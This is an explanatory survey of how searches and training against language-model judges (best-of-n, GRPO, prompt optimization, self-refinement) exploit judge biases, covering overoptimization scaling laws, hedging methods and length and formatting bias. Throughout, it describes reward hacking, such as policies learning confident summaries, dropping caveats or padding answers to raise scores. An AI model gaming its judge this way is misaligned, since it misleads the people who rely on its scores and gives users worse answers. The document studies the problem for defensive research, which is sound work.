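# Search and Optimization Against Language-Model Judges

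## What is a language-model judge, and what searches against it?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts text, usually another language model's answers. A developer writes a prompt asking the judge for a verdict, includes the question and the answer, and reads a number or letter from the reply. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards, to supply the reward when they train a model, to choose between prompts, and to let an agent check its own work before submitting it. Researchers also call them graders, verifiers or generative reward models.

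*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound and calls the rest "judges". A proof checker is sound because it will not accept a false proof. A judge will accept some bad answers, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

People use language-model judges because most requests have no exact check. Tests can show whether a program works, but there is no such test for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks in the first systematic study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Older automatic metrics measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, which helps little when many different posts would be acceptable. Human raters can judge such posts, but they are slow and expensive.

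### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord won't give back my deposit. What can I do?" A judge can grade an assistant's reply in four ways.

- It can score one answer by itself. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the number. The reply about the deposit might get a 7.
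- It can choose between two answers. Reply A gives the legal deadline, reply B only sympathizes, and the judge outputs "A".
- It can mark the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. "Gives the deadline" might carry 4 points, "advises a written demand" 3 and "mentions small-claims court" 3, so a reply that leaves out the court gets 7 out of 10.
- It can compare the answer with a reference answer, say one by a housing lawyer, and decide whether the two match.

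Whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them in pairs has a large effect on its choices. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values, so close answers often tied. On 7,000 matched pairs, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When the prompt asked directly which answer was better, the same model tied on only 3.9% of pairs, and its picks captured 61.2% of the possible gain over a random choice, up from 21.1%. About 500 of the pairs were very easy, which makes both figures look better. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

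A reference answer helps most where the judge is easy to mislead. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference in the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 had written the reference itself, and could solve such problems when asked separately, but it still made mistakes when shown a bad solution. References aren't always available. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) leaves one of its datasets out of the reference-based tests because no suitable reference answers exist.

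Rubrics turn a judgment into a sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the judge's mark on that criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses rubrics to train a research agent, credits concrete items with leaving less room for the judge's biases. A language model still has to decide whether the answer meets each item, so the errors move to a smaller scale and don't necessarily go away.

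### How well judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues reported the agreement figure that made language-model judges respectable. They collected six models' answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, and about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures drop to 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%.

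Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better, so easy comparisons raised the overall figure.

The same study, and many since, looked for systematic errors. The common ones are:

- length: longer answers get higher scores even when they add no information;
- position: an answer gains from coming first (or second) in a pair;
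- self-preference: a judge favours text that it wrote itself;
- confident tone: an authoritative answer gets credit even when it is wrong, according to a list of known biases in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which puts no figure on the effect.

Such a list goes out of date quickly, though perhaps less quickly than it seems. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers and found that Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in only 23.8% of cases, and GPT-4 in 65%. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges and found a preference for the first slot of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which he calls negligible. But Soumik used identical answers, which the 2023 judges also declared ties, so his result can't show that position bias has disappeared when answers are similar but not identical.

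### Four kinds of search

A small bias in a judge does little harm when the judge is used only to measure quality, but it becomes a problem when a process generates many candidates and keeps whichever the judge scores highest. For example, a hypothetical judge might score answers from 0 to 100 accurately, except that it adds two points to any answer that ends in a confident summary, such as "In short, write to your landlord today and you will get your money back."

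Best-of-*n* is the simplest search. A model writes *n* answers to a question, and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the best of eight replies about the deposit deserves an 81 and has no summary, while another deserves an 80 and has one. If the judge adds two points for a summary, it scores them 81 and 82, and the user gets the slightly worse reply. The search changes only which answer is selected, not the model, so nothing carries over to the next question.

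Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it writes. The model under training is the policy. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that paper). A reward model or judge scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

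$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive value become more likely and answers with a negative value less likely. A further term penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting model.

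When replies are otherwise equally good, that comparison removes the size of the invented judge's preference and keeps only its direction. Suppose four replies all deserve a 70, but one ends in a confident summary and gets a 72. After the subtraction and division, the reply with the summary gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. A bonus of twenty points or a tenth of a point would have given the same numbers. Over thousands of questions, the policy learns to write the summary every time, and it continues to do so after the judge is gone.

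*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the policy writes four answers per prompt and a fixed judge, the open model Qwen3-14B, grades each from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. In a variant, Qwen3-14B first turns each reference answer into a rubric, then grades the policy's answers against it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large production model that served as its own judge. DeepSeek-V3 gave feedback on its own open-ended answers, with a vote over several verdicts to make the feedback more stable.

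Prompt optimization edits the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. A program, often another language model, proposes a new wording, runs it on a batch of questions and keeps it if the average score rises. Suppose one reply in ten ends in a confident summary. The optimizer adds the line "Finish with a clear, confident conclusion", every reply now complies, and the average rises by 1.8 points, although the advice to tenants is the same as before. The new prompt then shapes every later answer. Anyone can read it, though, and deleting the added line undoes the damage, whereas a change to the weights is harder to inspect and reverse.

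Self-refinement is a loop in which one model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it. If the invented judge acts as the critic, it criticizes the ending as weak, the next draft ends on a firm promise, and the score rises by two points. This loop changes only the draft. Chen and colleagues point out that refined outputs are lost when the episode ends, whereas changes to an agent's harness (its prompts, tools and stored memory) accumulate. An agent that saves the note "always end firmly" therefore carries that change into later episodes.

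### Proxy score and true quality

All four searches raise the proxy score, which is the score the training judge gives. The training judge is the judge whose score the search optimizes, even when no weights change. Developers care about true quality, which the proxy score should measure. They cannot measure true quality directly, so they estimate it with human raters, with exact checks where these exist, or with a reference judge. A reference judge is a stronger or independent model that takes no part in the search, and it can also be wrong.

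Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as a proxy gap,

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

with $r^{\star}$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy. For the invented judge the gap is zero on most answers and −2 on those with a confident summary. Any search that maximizes $\tilde r$ will drift towards answers with a negative gap, simply because they score more than they deserve.

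Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Wang and colleagues use the term only for cases where true quality falls. The broader definition is more practical, since a policy that learns to add summaries has exploited the judge's errors even if its advice is no worse.

Overoptimization is the stage at which further search raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. With a fixed two-point bonus for including a summary, the harm would stop once every answer had one. If the bonus instead grew with the confidence of the wording, the policy could raise its score by dropping the caveat about tenants who damaged the flat, and then by promising that the landlord must pay. At some point, users would start getting bad advice while scores kept rising.

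*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a policy trained against a judge that writes out its verdicts. Headline benchmark results improved, but on tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. The developers had not validated the judge against the preferences of human speakers, and they did not release the policy.

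### Why agreement on a test set is weak evidence

A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time may not be safe to optimize against, because an agreement figure averaged across prompts can hide how poorly the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across the whole set, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Most of the variation in the scores was between prompts, which helps identify prompts with poor answers overall, but a search has to pick the best answer to a given prompt. Landesberg tested a single round of selection with a fixed policy and did not study repeated optimization.

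Repeated optimization adds a second problem because it changes the answers being judged. A test set contains answers that models wrote before anybody searched against the judge. If one in ten of them ends in a confident summary and the judge gives those answers two extra points, the bonus flips a few close comparisons and barely changes the judge's agreement with humans. Training against the judge then produces many more answers with confident summaries, which were rare in the test set. Tuning the judge's prompt on a small sample can mislead in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to 80% agreement with human labels on 15 code directories reached only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

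In the original MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average score for the model rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a little data can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 likes. MMLU doesn't measure helpfulness, so the fine-tuned model may well have been better to talk to, but GPT-4's score alone couldn't distinguish that from a model that had only learned the style.

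A second judge can sometimes show that a gain depends on the original judge. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports on seven models running in a continuous mode, in which the agent keeps thinking as time passes. All seven improved on the original judge, by up to 8.4%, but got worse on a judge from another model family. One of the seven was a base model that had never trained against any judge, so reward hacking can't fully explain the result. The original judge could also see the agents' private thinking, which a user would never hear. Removing that text eliminated most of the gain for six of the seven models.

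A rising score can still reflect real improvement. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three small models with GRPO against a purpose-built judge of how-to instructions, and their scores also rose on two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest model gained 13.2 points on the training judge and about 9.2 on each outside judge. Across the three models and two outside judges, the gain was smaller than on the training judge in five of six comparisons and slightly larger in the other. Because the outside judges are also language models, these comparisons would not reveal a bias shared by all three judges.

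## Why does more search make a judge's errors worse?

The score that a judge gives an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

The error $e$ is the proxy gap of Wang and colleagues with its sign reversed, so a positive error means the judge scored the answer too high. An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a search that keeps the top-scoring answer doesn't separate the two cases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where every bidder estimates what an item is worth and the winner is usually someone who estimated too high.

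The winner's curse makes the score misleading, but whether more search also makes the answers worse depends on the kind of error.

### Ordinary noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Among answers with the score $s$, the average quality is then

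$$E[r^{\star}\mid \tilde r=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^{\star})}{\mathrm{Var}(r^{\star})+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of any high score comes from quality and half from error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 16 answers scores about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is quality. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality. A perfect judge would have picked answers with a quality of about 1.8 from the 16 and 3.2 from the 1,000.

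The error in the chosen answer's score grows with more search, but so does the answer's quality. The score exaggerates the improvement, yet the user still gets a better answer from 1,000 candidates than from 16. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can't explain a fall in quality as search increases. Quality can fall only if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, or if the error depends on what is in the answer.

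### One rare answer that fools the judge

Suppose that once in 1,000 samples a policy writes a wrong answer that the judge scores above everything else. Half of the policy's other answers are right. Apart from this flaw, the judge scores every right answer above every wrong one.

Best-of-*n* gives the user a right answer if the *n* samples contain no trap and at least one right answer. The probability is

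$$0.999^{n}\,(1-0.5^{n})$$

As the number of samples grows, the chance that at least one is right rises quickly, while the chance that none hits the trap falls slowly. The user gets a right answer about 50% of the time with one sample, 93% with four and 98% with 16. Accuracy peaks at just under 99% with nine samples. By then the policy has almost always written a right answer, so extra samples mostly add chances of hitting the trap. Accuracy falls to 77% with 256 samples and 2% with 4,096, while the judge's average score keeps rising.

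The judge wrongly scores about one in 1,000 of the answers that the policy writes, but about 98 in 100 of those that best-of-4,096 selects. A test set would probably not have revealed this problem, because a random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none that the judge gets wrong.

### How far best-of-n moves the answers

The number of samples describes only one kind of search. To put different methods on one scale, researchers use KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula. Suppose that no two answers tie, and rank a policy's answers by score from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of *n* falls at the point $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density gives

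$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for 16 samples, 4.5 for 256 and 7.3 for 4,096. Past the first few samples, each doubling of *n* adds about 0.7 nats, so KL grows slowly relative to the compute used.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* soon returns the better one nearly every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to the true KL when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below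 1. This can hold for long replies, since each is very improbable, but not for single-letter answers.

The trap also shows the difference. If the trap is always the same string, a policy that returned only that string would have a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many samples it drew.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues with GPT-3 series models. They needed far more measurements than they could afford from human raters, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one.

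This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then served as the training judge, for best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, with the gold model as the reference judge.

As the search went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

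$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Both come from fitting the curve, and they differ between judges and between the two methods.

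The best-of-*n* peak follows from setting the slope to zero:

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^{*})=\frac{\alpha^{2}}{4\beta}$$

By the formula, the score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, though a caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. At twice that distance, the gain is zero. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or roughly 1,400 samples. The gain would return to zero only at 25 nats, which would take more samples than anyone can draw. For reinforcement learning, the same steps give a peak at $d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d^{*}$.

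Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then extended the search to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the new results matched the formula's predictions.

They attribute the two coefficients to the two kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the training judge's score, which lowers $\alpha$. The $\beta$ term comes mostly from answers unlike those the judge was trained on, where the features it rewards no longer track quality. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell only after more search. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size.

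A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but the two peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and for the same damage. A policy can drift in ways that add to the KL without affecting either score, so 10 nats of KL represents a different amount of search in each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the training judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

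These curves are all averages, and the results for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the training judge scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, a wrong answer that the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

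The labels for the smaller judges came from the gold model, so the curves don't measure any difference between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

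In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) cite that work as finding the same rise and fall.

Aouad and colleagues also explain the rising part of the curve. The largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The KL of best-of-*n* is about $\log n$, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the starting policy picks answers without regard to quality. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

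$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of preference comparisons behind the judge, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are best. By this formula, a developer who wants to make use of twice the KL has to square the number of comparisons, more or less.

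To test this, they ran a larger version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the training judges had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each judge, they found the best gold score at any *n* up to 8,192. With the smallest judge, growth in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 57.1% for growth in line with $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for this judge, though the square root fit better for the two larger judges. The comparisons came in blocks of 300 per prompt, so more comparisons always meant more prompts, and the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

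Their theory predicts that quality levels off rather than falls. In the part of the proof that builds a good policy, the judge's score is the best estimate of quality that can be made from the comparisons. For such a judge, expected quality always equals expected score, so more search can't lower quality. Quality falls only when a judge scores some answers higher than its evidence justifies, as the judge with the trap does.

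Neither experiment used a judge that follows a written prompt. Nobody can count the comparisons that went into such a judge, so the formula doesn't give a safe KL budget for it. Aouad and colleagues also left reinforcement learning for future work. They imitated it by reweighting answers the starting policy had already written.

### Other shapes, and hedging

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf and colleagues line up a policy's answers by the judge's score and look at how true quality changes along the ranking. A very large *n* draws only from the top of the ranking, so quality at the top decides how the curve ends. They describe four regimes:

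- Quality rises for as long as *n* grows.
- Quality rises and then falls, which is reward hacking in their terms. The trap produces this one.
- Quality falls and then rises, because the judge ranks ordinary answers badly but recognizes the best ones. They call it reward grokking.
- Quality falls from the first extra sample, because the judge prefers worse answers.

As *n* grows, true quality under best-of-*n* has at most one turning point if the quality of the answers changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking, as it does in the original trap example. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this limit holds for any bounded measure of true quality, but that claim is too strong. The limit fails if the trap example also includes a right answer that the policy writes once in a million samples and that the judge scores above the trap. Accuracy then climbs to 99%, drops to 2% at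 4,096 samples, and is back above 99% at ten million.

One remedy is to hedge, which means searching less than would maximize the judge's score. The simplest way is to sample fewer answers, using a smaller *n*. Another method, soft best-of-*n*, samples *n* answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde r}$, where $\tilde r$ is the judge's score. At $\lambda=0$ this ignores the judge, and at very large $\lambda$ it becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random before each search. It comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between score and KL divergence, and has only one setting to choose.

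An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the setting. It needs a batch of answers with both a judge's score and a measure of true quality. It replaces each score by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1, and for best-of-*n* it solves

$$\int_0^1 r^{\star}(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The solution is the *n* at which one more sample stops adding quality on average. In the trap example that is nine.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on an artificial judge. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the judge's ranking match true quality exactly, except at the top, where it placed worse answers higher. When this error affected 5% of the answers, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-*n* at about 50 samples or more. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and scored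 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning $\lambda$ found the peak when true quality rose and then fell, but when the judge's scores ran counter to true quality throughout, the best setting was one that ignored the judge.

HedgeTune depends on a batch of answers whose true quality is known, and this is its weak point. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the quality scores. HedgeTune would then find the best *n* according to that second judge, whose scores may include errors that the first judge also makes. HedgeTune can also miss rare errors. In the trap example, a batch of 500 answers probably won't include the trap, so the data would show quality rising with *n* throughout, and HedgeTune would not stop at nine.

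### When more search does no harm

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the clearest exception. If a judge adds the same amount to every answer's true score, the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-*n* picks the same answer it would have picked with the true scores. The same holds if the judge adds ten points to every answer about tenancy law and none to answers about cooking, because best-of-*n* and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt and the ten points cancel.

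Best-of-*n* can only return an answer that the policy wrote, so it rarely finds errors that the policy rarely triggers. If the trap turned up once in a billion samples instead of once in 1,000, best-of-4,096 would hit it on about four in a million questions. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every string, so the practical limit is how many samples a developer can draw. Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common after rewarding it a few times, so its outcome depends on how often the policy produces that answer during training.

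It would be convenient if staying close to the starting policy were always safe, and there is a bound of that sort. Wahi derives it from standard inequalities. If the judge's errors lie within a range of width $M$ (here a range of errors, not a number of comparisons), then the average error can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

between the starting policy and the optimized one. The bound is loose. Suppose that scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, so that $M$ can be as large as 2, and that the judge starts out right on average. At half a nat the bound already permits an average error of 1, the largest possible. The formula for best-of-*n* puts four samples at 0.64 nats.

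Distance from the starting model also doesn't determine which of two policies exploits the judge more. In a counterexample by Wahi, a model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a judge gives one of them a point. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the model by shifting probability away from the overrated output, and the judge's average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another exploits the judge by shifting probability towards that output, and the error rises to 0.40 even though the policy moves only 0.013 nats.

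### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi uses this to compare three places where a search can act: the model's weights, the selection among its answers, and persistent text such as a prompt or stored memory. Wahi proves that if one set of policies contains another, the larger set's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the smaller set's. This partly supports the guess that weights are the most dangerous place to search because training can change the most. However, a particular training run may not be able to reproduce everything a prompt can do, and a search through the larger set may not find its worst member.

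Wahi uses a small calculation to show how much the result depends on where the judge goes wrong. It has five possible outputs with fixed starting probabilities, which give an average quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wahi represents each method mathematically and reports no new experiments with language models. Training can reweight the five outputs freely, while prompting can only adjust a single parameter within a limited range. Selection is ordinary best-of-*n*, computed exactly.

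The first judge overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. Reweighting raises quality to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Selection peaks at 0.68 but ends near 0.10, because 4,096 samples nearly always include the rarest of the five outputs, which the judge scores highest even though its quality is 0.10. The prompt can't be adjusted enough to get that far, so quality ends at 0.60.

The second judge overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of what the model produces. All three methods now do harm. The prompt is no longer protected, because the exploit is well within the dial's range. Quality drops to 0.04, while the judge's average score reaches 0.87.

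The dial is a crude model of a prompt, and Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave like it. Still, none of the three methods was safest against every judge. The prompt did best under the first judge only because its range was limited, and a real prompt has no such built-in limit on behaviour. Developers can restrict how many words or examples an optimizer may add, which makes its changes easier to review. But limiting edits doesn't limit KL, because one added line can change most of a model's answers, while a long addition may change hardly any. Wahi therefore recommends counting the edits and also measuring how much the answers have changed on a separate set of questions.

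## How do length and style come to stand in for quality?

Longer answers are often better. A reply to the tenant who wants a deposit back needs to cover the legal deadline, the written demand and the small-claims court, which usually takes more words than covering the deadline alone. Headings and bullet points help a reader find the deadline. Even a confident tone is some evidence of quality, because people who know the law often hedge less than people who are guessing. A judge that gives some credit for length, layout and confidence may therefore agree with human raters more often than a judge that ignores them, at least while nobody is writing answers to raise its scores.

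### What recent judges prefer

Soumik's study of five judges found almost no position bias but much larger effects of length and formatting. To test length, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. To test formatting, Soumik used another 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

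| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges weren't just counting words. When Soumik cut complete answers short, all five preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of pairs.

People might also find markdown easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the formatted pairs. The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people and 30 pairs are only a rough measure of human preference, but the gap between the annotators and most of the judges is wide. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

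### From correlation to target

The harm from such a preference depends on how often it misleads. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that informativeness misled in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original data and 50% on the rebalanced data.

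Optimization causes the same kind of shift. Before training, a policy writes a long reply mostly when there is a lot to cover. Once training rewards length, the policy can also score well by repeating the deadline in three different ways. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists flattery and inflated politeness alongside length and formatting as features that training amplifies, because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

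Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, optimized 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models trained on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token bins. Improvement within these bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the other 98% came from the shift to longer answers.

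The share that remained was higher on the other two datasets, at 27% for synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions. The 2% for WebGPT is also unreliable, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues next threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone, with

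$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer has the target length $L$. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time. With the ordinary reward model the figure was 58%. On the other two datasets, the length reward did one point better than the reward model.

Length alone doesn't explain the annotators' preferences. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the answers got even longer and the win rate dropped to 53%. Some of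 the gain from training for length may therefore have reflected better answers.

Training against a judge can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for following instructions, and its average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. Rubrics that mostly reward coverage can make answers longer, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), where a trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters.

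### Length control in AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval leaderboard gives 805 instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model's win rate can change considerably just by asking it for shorter or longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against itself. When they told it to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

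Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict for model $m$ against baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the two models. In the second term, $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\phi$ is the effect of a difference in length. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gets little more credit than a long one. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

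The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction from the results of all the models together.
2. For each model separately, fit the other coefficients to the judge's verdicts on its answers.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the win probability on every instruction, and take the average.

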